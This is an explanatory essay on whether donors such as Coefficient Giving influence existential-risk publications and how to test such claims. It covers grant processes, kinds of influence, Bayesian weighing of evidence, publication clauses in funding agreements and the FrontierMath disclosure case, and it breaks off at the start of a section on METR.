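# Whether funders shape published research on existential risk, and how to find out

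## How existential risk research is funded and what a grant investigator does

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Existential risk researchers study how likely such events are and what could prevent them. The field is small, a few donors pay for much of it, and some researchers say the money has affected what they and their colleagues publish.

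Many people come to the field through longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its proponents usually argue that if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, so even slightly reducing the chance of extinction could do a great deal of good.

People who care about the long-term future can want different things from it. An s-risk (the "s" stands for suffering) is a risk of future suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if a civilisation spread through space and took some cruel practice with it. Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or new lives. Someone with such a view may work on s-risks and also oppose extinction, but need not think that a huge future population is good in itself. To a newcomer, some of the arguments can sound like indifference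 to whether humanity survives, so a funder whose main aim is to prevent extinction may care how a grantee writes about them. This is relevant to the $1,000,000 grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2019 to the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose researchers worked on s-risks.

### Who pays

The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion, and had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that this outside money went mostly to global health, so the new donors have probably diversified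 existential risk research funding less than those totals suggest.

A good total for existential risk research as a whole is hard to come by. The closest substitute is a tally for AI safety, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder, and it warns that many of the numbers are best guesses. These are the nine largest funders by expected giving in 2026:

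| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Over a dozen donors |
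| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn; Moskovitz from 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

With the smaller funders added, the 2025 column totals about $566 million, and Coefficient Giving's share is 72%. The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, and the share drops to 54%. The second percentage is much less reliable, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI grants by November. The forecasts also change a lot. A summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, for example, put Longview's figure for the year at $350 million.

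Counting by fund also hides donors who appear more than once. Moskovitz pays for $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the rest. Both men back Lightcone Commons as well. A researcher who leaves Coefficient Giving for a second funder, and then a third, may find some of the same money behind all of them. (There are double counts too, since some of these funders give to each other.)

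The bulletin also leaves out a lot of funding. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database lacked a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and another of more than $70 million over two years. The table has no row for university salaries, government programmes or AI companies' spending on their own safety staff. Some money from these sources goes into joint pools, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has over £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but no published figure for each. The bulletin mostly omits work on pandemics and nuclear war, but includes training courses and policy advocacy. The 72% is therefore one funder's share of one kind of philanthropy, and doesn't measure the share of published papers that the funder paid for.

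How an author's employer is funded matters more for judging a particular publication than how the field is funded. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received commitments of over $30 million during 2025, and listed five principal supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* entry, which copies the funder's summary, lists a September 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy of $28,675,000 over three years. Unless the total was well above $30 million, that grant was nearly all of it, so an organization with several funders can still depend heavily on one.

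### One grant from enquiry to renewal

Suppose a small institute wants three years of funding for a research programme. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps such a grant would go through today, though the steps may have been different in 2019.

**Enquiry.** A grant investigator usually finds the institute, rather than the other way round, and arranges a first conversation. An interested investigator then writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. The funder has already affected the literature by choosing whom to call. The institute may also have picked its topics with that call in mind.

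**Investigation.** This stage typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the institute's time. The investigator and the institute discuss the planned work, the likely difficulties, the amount, and what the institute would do with grants of different sizes. This stage probably gives a funder more room to affect a text than any other before payment. The investigator could praise one line of research, express doubts about another, or ask for a change to a draft before there is any grant agreement to record it. Because they are also discussing the size of the grant, the institute could take a comment about a paper as a hint about money, even if the investigator didn't mean it that way.

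The investigator writes a longer case recommending the grant, and senior staff decide with the investigator whether to approve it, often within two weeks and normally without further input from the institute. Occasionally the senior staff want the proposal changed, for example to narrow its focus, and the investigator passes the request to the institute. Because the institute hears the request second-hand, it may be unable to tell whether it comes from the funder as a whole or from one member of staff.

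**Agreement.** Coefficient Giving generally does not pay grants directly. It recommends them to a partner, which does legal checks and makes the formal decision. One partner is Good Ventures. Others, including the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, handle money for many donors. Over 99.5% of the grants that passed the previous stage have received their money, so the decision is effectively made before this one. Any written limit on publication would normally be in the grant agreement. Before asking to see it, it helps to find out which body signed it, because a grant often comes from an entity with a different name, as Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains.

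**Payment.** In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for American nonprofits other than universities, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. Until the institute is paid, the funder can still withdraw. Manifund reports that on 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation it had announced three days earlier, because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Those statements may not have been research, but other grantees could still infer that what they publish might affect their funding. If a grant is paid in instalments, the risk of withdrawal lasts until the final payment.

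**Progress.** For most grants, the investigator asks for an update about every six months, by phone or through a form. Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default. When the Silicon Valley Community Foundation requires them for its own legal reasons, Coefficient Giving says it typically never sees them and does not use them in deciding on renewal. The investigator therefore learns about the work largely through conversation, and would most naturally comment on a forthcoming paper that way too, perhaps leaving no written record.

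By default, the funder publishes a web page that briefly describes the grant and the reasons for it. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving usually does this within a few months, and it rarely keeps a grant private, for instance where publicity would endanger the grantee. The funder writes this page, so it may emphasise parts of the programme that the researchers would not. The researchers' papers may not mention the grant, since Coefficient Giving lets grantees decide whether to acknowledge it.

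**Renewal.** As the end date approaches, an investigator assesses the institute again, now with its record under the last grant as evidence. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives the fullest account of this stage, though it describes a different part of the organisation. The farm animal welfare team aims to start at least three months before the grant closes, and asks for a budget, new goals and a list of the main accomplishments. If it declines to renew, it often funds one more year at the same annual level, but doesn't guarantee this. For a research institute, the accomplishments would mostly be publications. By this time the institute has staff to pay, so the prospect of renewal can influence any paper it writes during the three years, even if the investigator never mentions a paper.

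### The grant investigator

A grant investigator is the funder's staff member who examines a proposed grant and argues for or against it. Grantees deal with the funder mostly through this person, who calls them, relays objections and may well handle the renewal.

Investigators have had considerable, though not complete, latitude. According to an older Open Philanthropy post, up to 40% of a program officer's grantmaking could go to grants that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who later became chief executive, might not be convinced were a good idea, as long as the two could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Up to another 10% needed only basic checks. Some senior staff still have a small pool for such "discretionary" grants.

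Investigators and grantees often know each other well. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many of the organisation's staff are active in, or have close personal ties to, the communities that benefit from its grants. The organisation sees this as an advantage, because such people know the field, but also as a source of conflicts. Each investigator must keep a list, updated at least once a year, of relevant relationships and financial interests: family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, mentees and anyone who supports them financially. The legal team reviews the list and recommends a remedy, ranging from telling the other approvers to using an independent reviewer or full recusal. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure the approvers know of any conflict. The organisation also discourages staff from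 sitting on grantees' boards.

A 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy gives the example of a staff member who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner. This counts as a conflict under the policy, but recusal is only one of the possible responses.

These measures mainly protect against favouritism, which is a different problem from pressure on a text. An investigator who believes a paper would do harm, and tells its author so, may have no private interest to declare. The public summary of the policy contains no rule about what an investigator may say to a grantee about a draft. The lists of relationships go to the legal team, and outsiders do not see them. Both versions are recent, so they are poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy required of its staff in 2019.

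Outsiders used to have a fair chance of learning who had investigated a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* describes a procedure in which the communications team drafted the grant's page, the investigator approved the wording, and the grantee sometimes saw it too. Longterm Wiki's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine* entry includes a copy of one such page, about a $452,545 grant for a meeting on risky biological research. The page opens with the investigator's name, Jaime Yassif, and a note that she and the academies' staff had reviewed the text.

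The investigator's name no longer seems to be a standard part of a grant's page, though this is based on only a handful of entries from a database of more than 2,000 grants. The September 2025 summary for FAR.AI does not name an investigator. Neither does the text on the Good Ventures site for a 2025 grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety. A mid-2025 list from Open Philanthropy does name an investigator in one entry, apparently just to explain how she had heard of the grantee. EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also publishes less detail than it used to. *EA Funds has a public grants database* describes a move from reports in which fund managers gave their reasoning to a plain list of projects, recipients and amounts. For a newer grant, anyone checking a claim of influence will probably have to ask the funder or the grantee who the investigator was.

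## What counts as a funder shaping a publication

Suppose a researcher at a small institute drafts a paper on extinction risk, including a section arguing that some futures would be worse than extinction. Before the paper is published, the institute's main funder renews its grant. The published version lacks the section, and a critic says the funder shaped the paper. This accusation is too vague to check, because the critic might mean that a contract ruled the section out, or only that the researcher became afraid to publish it. A copy of the contract would settle the first claim but would be little help with the second.

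A more useful, counterfactual definition is that a funder influenced a publication if acting differently would have changed what the text said or whether it appeared. Under this definition, a critic has to say who did what, when, and which text would have appeared instead. For example, a critic might claim that in March the grant investigator told the institute's director that a section could hurt the renewal, and that the published paper would have included the section if the investigator had kept quiet. That claim could be false in several ways, and old drafts or emails might show it.

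The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined power similarly, as a difference between two probabilities. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays if left alone, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The threat therefore gives the professor a power of 0.98 over the student's reading. For the missing section, the equivalent is the chance that the institute cuts it if the investigator objects, minus the chance if she doesn't. Nobody can observe both cases for a single paper, so the number is always an estimate.

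Dahl adds two requirements that are easy to check. The act must come before the response, and the two people must have some connection. If a draft from January already lacks the section, the investigator's remark in March did not cause the omission, though the researcher may have been nervous about the funder since before January. Intent is not required, so an investigator who was only making conversation can still have influenced the paper.

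This definition is deliberately broad. It covers a paper that exists only because a grant paid for it, and a correction that an author made because someone at the funder spotted a mistake. Such influence is often harmless or good, so anyone who objects to it needs to say more than that it occurred, starting with how it happened.

### Five routes

The section might have disappeared because of a formal condition, a written term that the recipient must meet to receive or keep the money. In March 2025, for example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder of medical research, told its staff to review awards for language about diversity, equity and inclusion before releasing money. If a project did not support such activities but its paperwork contained the language, staff were to request a version without it, according to *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and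 Wang, 2026). NIH later described renegotiated titles and abstracts as terms of award.

An implicit condition is an unwritten link between what a recipient publishes and its chance of getting a grant or the size of that grant. The investigator may hint at the link, or the director may infer it from which institutes have their grants renewed. The link exists only if the funder would decide differently depending on what the recipient published.

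An informal request is a wish about a publication that the funder expresses outside the grant agreement, whether or not money depends on it. The director might go along with one because she fears for the grant, because the investigator has persuaded her, or because agreeing is easier than arguing.

A funder influences research by selection when it chooses whom and what to fund but doesn't try to change the text. For example, a funder might renew one institute's grant because its staff were already losing interest in a subject, and turn down another institute whose staff were not. Less would then be published on the subject than under a different funder, even though nobody removed anything from a paper.

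Anticipatory self-censorship is withholding or softening work for fear of a funder's reaction when the funder has asked for nothing. Suppose a researcher cuts a section from a paper before her grant comes up for renewal. Because the funder did nothing, we can't ask what she would have written if it hadn't acted. A natural test is whether she would have kept the section if the funder had credibly promised not to count it against the renewal. If so, fear of the funder explains the cut. If she cut it because she had come to doubt her argument, the promise would have made no difference, and the funder had no influence.

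One form of influence can lead to another. A director who receives an informal request from a funder may start to believe that the funding carries an implicit condition, and within a few months she may be cutting material that nobody mentioned.

### Conditionality, true and believed

How much money really depends on a text? Conditionality is a measure of this:

conditionality = P(grant | recipient complies) − P(grant | recipient declines)

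Both probabilities refer to the same institute with the same proposal. Comparing institutes that complied with others that declined could mislead, since weak applicants may be the most likely to comply. A value of 0 means that the grant doesn't depend on whether the institute complies, and a value of 1 means that the institute is certain to get the grant if it complies and certain not to if it declines. The value could be negative if the funder thinks less of grantees who comply. If the likely penalty for declining is a smaller grant, comparing expected amounts makes more sense.

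Conditionality describes how the funder responds to the author, whereas Dahl's number describes how the author responds to the funder. The two can differ a lot. A funder could make a grant depend entirely on a cut to the paper, and a stubborn researcher could still refuse to make it.

The author can act only on the conditionality she believes in. Suppose the institute's real chance of renewal is 0.6 with or without the section, so the true conditionality is zero. The director thinks the chance is 0.8 without the section and 0.4 with it, a believed conditionality of 0.4. If the grant is worth $1 million, keeping the section seems to cost her 0.4 × $1 million, or $400,000, in expected funding. Few directors would give up that much expected funding to keep four pages. The section is then missing even though the funder may never have heard of it and its staff could honestly deny that there was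 any condition.

Something similar happened at NIH in 2003, when members of Congress attacked its grants for research on sexual behaviour. The agency received a list of more than 250 grants, many of them on sex or drug use. It defended every grant and withdrew none. Kempner later surveyed the 162 researchers involved, and 82 answered (*The Chilling Effect*, 2008). Of those, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications, and a further 17% said they had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them.

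The case is an imperfect example of zero conditionality. NIH kept paying for existing grants, but it may have become warier of new ones, as 55% of respondents believed. The researchers also told Kempner that NIH project officers often recommended the rewording, so some of what looks like self-censorship began with an informal request. About 10% said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicise their work, which would count as negative power on Dahl's measure.

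Vague rules probably make researchers more likely to believe that their funding depends on what they publish. A woman quoted in R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration* said of the climate at the agency that people who fear retaliation and don't know what is allowed will guess at the limit and stay well within it.

The director can also make the opposite error. If publishing the section would lower the institute's chance of renewal by 0.4 but the director believes it would have no effect, the institute will publish it and its chance of renewal will fall. If this happened to enough institutes, those that kept such sections would gradually run out of money, and the literature would change without anyone censoring it.

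### Open to whom?

A funder's condition can be open to one audience and secret from another, depending on who has been told about it.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows how this can happen. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the agreement required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement, and OpenAI gave it only ahead of announcing its o3 model that December. Readers of the first versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore knew about neither the sponsor nor the restriction.

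Fortune (2025) reported that a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had not been told about OpenAI's funding, and that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. In the discussion under that post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he wrote that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was providing funding, but not which lab, and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the source. Epoch AI later stated that the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Both accounts could be true if the contract only prohibited naming OpenAI.

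That restriction concerned the sponsor's identity, not the mathematics, but a limit on content could be passed on the same way. A funder might state a condition to a director, who presents it to her staff as house style. If the institute also gives small grants, its grantees might take the condition for ordinary editorial advice. The readers of the research matter most, because they rely on the text and cannot allow for a limit they don't know about.

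### Some hard cases

A grant investigator reads a draft and comments that the second argument fails. The author agrees and removes it. The funder has influenced the text, since without the comment the argument would still be there. Whether the money mattered depends on how the author would have responded to the same comment from a colleague with no money to give. If she would have removed the argument just as readily, the reasoning persuaded her, but if she would have ignored the colleague, she was probably responding to the funder's position. An author may not know which it was, so even a sincere denial is weaker evidence than it seems.

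Suppose the investigator asks for a milder title. This is an informal request, even if she adds that the grant is safe whatever the author decides. If the author refuses, the funder has tried to influence the publication and failed. If the author changes the title because a journal editor had already insisted on it, the funder's request didn't influence the publication. Whether the request also carried an implicit condition depends on what would have happened to the grant if the author had refused, which the wording alone can't establish.

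A funder that pays for research on only one question is practising selection. The grant agreement will probably restrict the money to that question, which is a formal condition on how the institute spends it. A term that stopped the institute from publishing on other questions with other people's money would be much more serious. Researchers will also move towards a question that pays. Kempner notes that fitting a research agenda to funders' priorities is an everyday part of raising money, and she does not call it self-censorship. That seems right when a researcher is following an advertised priority, but it is harder to defend when the researcher is hiding a conclusion that she thinks the funder would dislike.

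Finally, an organisation may write rules for its staff about what to publish, hoping a funder will approve. If the funder asked for nothing, the managers are engaging in anticipatory self-censorship, but for the staff the rules may be a condition of employment. If someone at the funder hinted that such rules would help, there may be an implicit condition. If someone at the funder asked for changes to the rules, there was an informal request. The managers may also simply believe in the rules. Knutsson (2019), a critic of guidelines that the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that year, asked Open Philanthropy whether its grant was "explicitly or implicitly conditioned" on them. That question distinguishes some of these possibilities in a way that asking about "influence" would not.

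### What evidence would support each route

| Route | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Formal condition | A signed term that limits what the recipient may publish | The complete agreement, with any amendments and side letters, and no such term in it |
| Implicit condition | A message that links the text to the grant; similar grantees who declined and lost money | Similar grantees who declined and got their usual renewal |
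| Informal request | Comments on a draft, notes of a call, or an account from someone who took part; a change that closely follows the wish | An earlier draft that already contains the change; full correspondence with no such wish |
| Selection | Rejected applicants of similar quality whose views differ from those of the successful ones; authors who wrote the same things before the grant | Grants to people on both sides, roughly in line with the good applications from each |
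| Anticipatory self-censorship | A message from the time in which the author gives the funder's likely reaction as her reason; more cuts among authors who depend on the funder | The same cuts among authors who don't depend on it |

Evidence against one route of influence may not count against the others. For instance, a grant agreement that places no conditions on what the grantee publishes is good evidence against a formal condition but almost no evidence against an implicit one.

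Comparing texts over time can show that something changed, but not how or why. Xie and colleagues examined 5,461 continuing NIH awards whose 2024 summaries contained a term from a later screening list. In 2025, 39.7% of the summaries contained none of those terms. A year earlier, the same had happened to 4 of 5,242 summaries. Ordinary editing is very unlikely to explain so large an increase. But the records don't show who made the edits, and researchers may have made some of them before any official asked. NIH's instructions to its staff suggest that the edits were a condition of funding, which the comparison alone could not have shown.

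Self-censorship is harder to detect because the funder may not have requested anything. One way to look for it is to compare authors who have more to lose with authors who have less. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, did this with economics papers after the press published a list of words that US agencies were flagging in early 2025. The share of papers that used flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at universities more reliant on federal money, relative to less reliant ones. The fall was not confined to papers that acknowledged federal funding, so direct pressure through a paper's own grant probably doesn't fully explain it.

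This evidence is only suggestive. The 2.5-point estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). When Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of by the whole team's, the fall was 1.2 points and could easily have been chance. Their study used about 15,000 American papers. Existential risk research is so much smaller that a similar study would probably miss an effect of that size.

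For informal requests, witnesses are often the only source, and specific questions are likely to get better answers than "did the funder pressure you?" McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked the authors of published health trials about seven things that a funder might have done:

- show reluctance to publish unfavourable findings
- delay publication until a better moment
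- ask for different conclusions
- ask the author to leave out certain findings
- discourage the author from presenting results to certain groups
- try to discredit members of the team
- change the methods in a way likely to give a more welcome result

Of the 98 authors who answered, 18 reported at least one of these. None of the 18 had purely philanthropic or industry funding, though those groups were small. Half of the authors approached did not respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 59%. McCrabb and colleagues also started from published papers, so they could not have found a trial whose results a funder had kept entirely unpublished.

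### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its new odds. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to use this method on single historical cases, where there is no large sample to count.

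They advise comparing the claim with a specific rival explanation rather than simply with its negation. A suspect's glove at a crime scene is strong evidence if the only other possible culprit is a stranger, but much weaker if the other is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. For the missing section, the claim could be that the funder made the renewal conditional on the cut, and the rival could be that the author cut the section for her own reasons and the funder never raised it.

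Suppose a reader starts by giving the claim a 20% chance. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funder refuses to answer questions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| An email from the funder states the condition | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 | 96% |
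| A full search finds no such email | 0.7 | 0.997 | 0.7 | 15% |

A chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The refusal multiplies the odds by 1.5 to give 0.375, which is a chance of 27% (0.375 ÷ 1.375). The effect is small because funders often have innocent reasons not to discuss a grant. If this funder never discusses individual grants, the refusal is equally likely whether or not it shaped the publication, so the chance stays at 20%.

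The email multiplies the odds by 100, to 25, which is a probability of 96% (25 ÷ 26). If the claim is true, the chance of finding such an email is only 0.3, since people may state a condition on the phone or delete the message. The email is still strong evidence because the chance of finding it if the rival were true is just 0.003, which allows for a forgery or a junior employee who overstated the funder's position. A reader who thought such forgeries and overstatements were ten times as common would end up at 71%.

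Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that a particular person made a statement as the evidence, rather than the content of the statement. If a former employee reports that a funder set a condition, the reader should ask how likely she would be to say so if the funder had set one, and how likely if it hadn't, given what she could have known and any grudge she might hold.

Pieces of evidence can also overlap. If the institute refuses to answer as well, its refusal may add little, because the two organisations may have taken the same legal advice or agreed not to discuss the matter. Either would make the second refusal likely once the first had happened. If its probability given the first was 0.95 under the claim and 0.9 under the rival, the reader should move only from 27% to 28%. Treating it as independent evidence, with another likelihood ratio of 1.5, would take the reader to 36%.

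Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, try to answer standing doubts about whether the method is worth the trouble. Fairfield and Charman concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is partly arbitrary. They suggest that an investigator could report the ratios and let readers supply their own priors. Two people who disagree about a funder can then at least see whether they disagree about the email or about what they believed before seeing it.

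The 96% applies only to the claim that the funder set a condition. The author might have received the email, ignored it, and cut the section a month later because a reviewer found a flaw in the argument. Showing that the condition changed the paper would require more evidence, such as the reviewer's report and the drafts from before and after the email.

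## Checking written agreements for limits on publication

A formal condition is the easiest kind of influence to check because it is written down. It is usually a publication clause, a contract term that gives a funder or sponsor the right to review, delay, change or veto publication. But several other terms can restrict a paper just as effectively, so anyone who obtains an agreement should read all of it.

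### What to look for

| Term | What it lets a funder do | What makes it milder |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Read a draft and comment before publication | A fixed period, after which the authors may publish |
| Delay | Hold a paper back | A maximum length and a stated reason |
| Editing or redaction | Reword or remove passages | A narrow list of what may go, and a right to mark the gaps |
| Veto | Stop the paper altogether | Little, though a right of appeal helps |
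| Ownership of data | Refuse permission to use the results, even if the authors may write what they like | A permanent licence for the authors to analyse and publish |
| Confidentiality about the funding | Keep readers from learning who paid or on what terms | Permission to name the funder and describe any limits |
| Non-disparagement | Treat criticism of the funder as a breach of contract | An exception for research findings |
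| Termination without cause | Stop paying at any time without giving a reason | A notice period, and payment for finished work |

The definitions deserve a careful read, particularly the definition of confidential information. If it includes the research results, an ordinary confidentiality clause can let the funder block publication. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, described a contract it had seen between an AI company and a firm that evaluates its models. The terms of such a contract can bar the firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent.

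Terms can also limit publication more in combination than they would separately. Suppose an institute is due $900,000 in three yearly payments, under an agreement that lets the funder review drafts and terminate without cause, but not veto publication. In month 20 the funder reads a draft and dislikes it. The funder can't stop the paper, but it can cancel the last $300,000 without giving a reason, and the institute's director probably considered that risk before she sent the draft.

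Some limits have a good reason. A funder of research on engineered pathogens may want someone to check a draft for information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. A clause for this should state its purpose and who decides what to remove. If it lets the funder remove anything "sensitive", the funder could use it to remove embarrassing arguments as well as dangerous instructions.

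It is also worth checking whether a restriction continues after the grant ends, and whether it covers work the institute does with other funders' money. The institute's employment contracts matter too, because they may let a manager block any paper even if the funder's agreement leaves the institute free to publish.

### How to get hold of an agreement

The simplest way to check an agreement is to ask the funder and the institute for a copy, or at least for the clauses that concern publication. Either may need the other's permission to share it. A summary is less useful, since the person writing it may not think of a termination clause as a limit on publication.

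Public grant pages help to establish which agreements exist. Epoch AI, for example, lists donations of $70,000 or more, with the donor, the month, the amount and sometimes the purpose. One entry is a $22,732,096 grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such a list is useful for deciding which donors' agreements to ask for, but it doesn't give the terms and may leave out payments for commissioned work. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, tested the company's published "Transparency Lists" of 218 researchers it funded. They searched a database for every study from 2008 to 2016 that declared direct funding from the brand, and tried to rebuild the lists from the results. The same method would find grants that a funder's own database omits, as long as the authors acknowledged them.

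A freedom-of-information request can produce the agreement and emails about it if one party is a public university or a government body. Freedom-of-information laws usually don't cover private nonprofits, which include many of the institutes that study existential risk. Released documents may also have passages blacked out as trade secrets.

Medical researchers have learned a lot from the files that ethics committees keep on research with human participants. Those files would help with a survey or an experiment about existential risk, but not with a philosophy paper, which an ethics committee would not normally have seen.

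Lawsuits can make private documents public. Litigation over the painkiller rofecoxib, for instance, released company papers that researchers later used to study ghostwriting in medical journals. Leaks are the remaining source. A leaked contract is good evidence of what two parties agreed, if it is genuine and complete, but poor evidence of what other grantees signed.

### What happened when researchers compared agreements with papers

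The best evidence on how often papers reveal such terms comes from clinical trials, where the protocol (the plan sent to an ethics committee) often describes the sponsor's publication rights.

Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) compared the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials, approved by Danish ethics committees in 1994–95, with the resulting journal articles. They used Danish protocols because they had failed to get access to protocols in the UK. Forty of the 44 protocols constrained publication. In 22 trials the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and 18 had other constraints. The sponsor could see the data as they accumulated in 16 trials, and could stop another 16 at any time for any reason. None of the articles mentioned any of these terms. A second set of 44 protocols, from 2004, contained similar constraints.

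Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, did the same on a larger scale. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada gave them full access to protocols approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 647 trials with industry involvement, 456 had protocols that mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those (86%), the company could block a manuscript or at least review it, and in 39 it had no such right. The other 24 protocols referred to a separate document that Kasenda and colleagues couldn't get.

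They then looked for the resulting articles and found 268 for the trials whose terms they could read:

| What the article told its readers | Protocol restricted publication | Protocol left the authors free |
|---|---|---|
| The company could review or block the paper | 45 | 1 |
| No constraints | 18 | 7 |
| Nothing on the subject | 177 | 20 |
| Total | 240 | 28 |

These counts show how much a reader can learn from the article alone. Before the reader opens it, the chance that its authors were free to publish is 28 in 268, or about 10%. If the article doesn't mention an agreement, the chance is 20 in 197, also about 10%, so the omission is almost no evidence either way. If the article states or suggests that its authors had no constraints, the chance rises to 7 in 25, or 28%, but most of these articles came from trials whose protocols restricted publication.

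The 86% combines vetoes with rights of review, which are far less threatening because they only let a sponsor comment. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately, but the wording was too ambiguous. They also didn't ask the investigators whether a company had ever used its rights, so we can't tell from the study how many papers changed. A clause that nobody invokes might have no effect, or it might deter everyone from submitting a manuscript the company would reject.

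Reading an institution's policy does not replace reading the signed agreement. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would not let an industry sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results should be published. That doesn't contradict the 86% figure, because the countries differ and a right to review is weaker than a right to revise. But someone who saw only the schools' answers would probably have guessed that restrictive terms were rare.

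None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for existential risk research, because the protocols are more than twenty years old and drug companies have products to sell, which foundations generally don't. The finding that authors seldom describe the terms of their agreements unless someone makes them probably does apply.

### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath case combined two of the terms in the first table: confidentiality about funding and funder ownership. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for this set of mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI, and had the statements and solutions for all but 50, which were held out.

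When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, whereas earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune. Readers would have wanted to know that OpenAI had most of the problems and their answers. Having them doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

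The contractor who complained publicly was mainly concerned about the people who wrote the problems. The Decoder, summarising the complaint, said there were more than 60 of them and that they remained uninformed even after the o3 announcement. They had signed their own non-disclosure agreements, which covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI explains only part of the delay in disclosing the funding. The restriction ended around 20 December, but the contractor wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch AI did not tell contributors about the funding then. After that date, Epoch AI stayed silent by choice or oversight. The published description of the contract also comes from Epoch AI, which had a reason to emphasise how much the contract restricted it. Even the full contract would not have shown everything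 the two had agreed, since Epoch AI said it also had a verbal agreement with OpenAI about the material.

### AI companies and the people who evaluate their models

Some research on AI risk depends on access to models and records that only the developer has. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, publishes reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, often before or around their release. It has been unusually open about the terms of its access.

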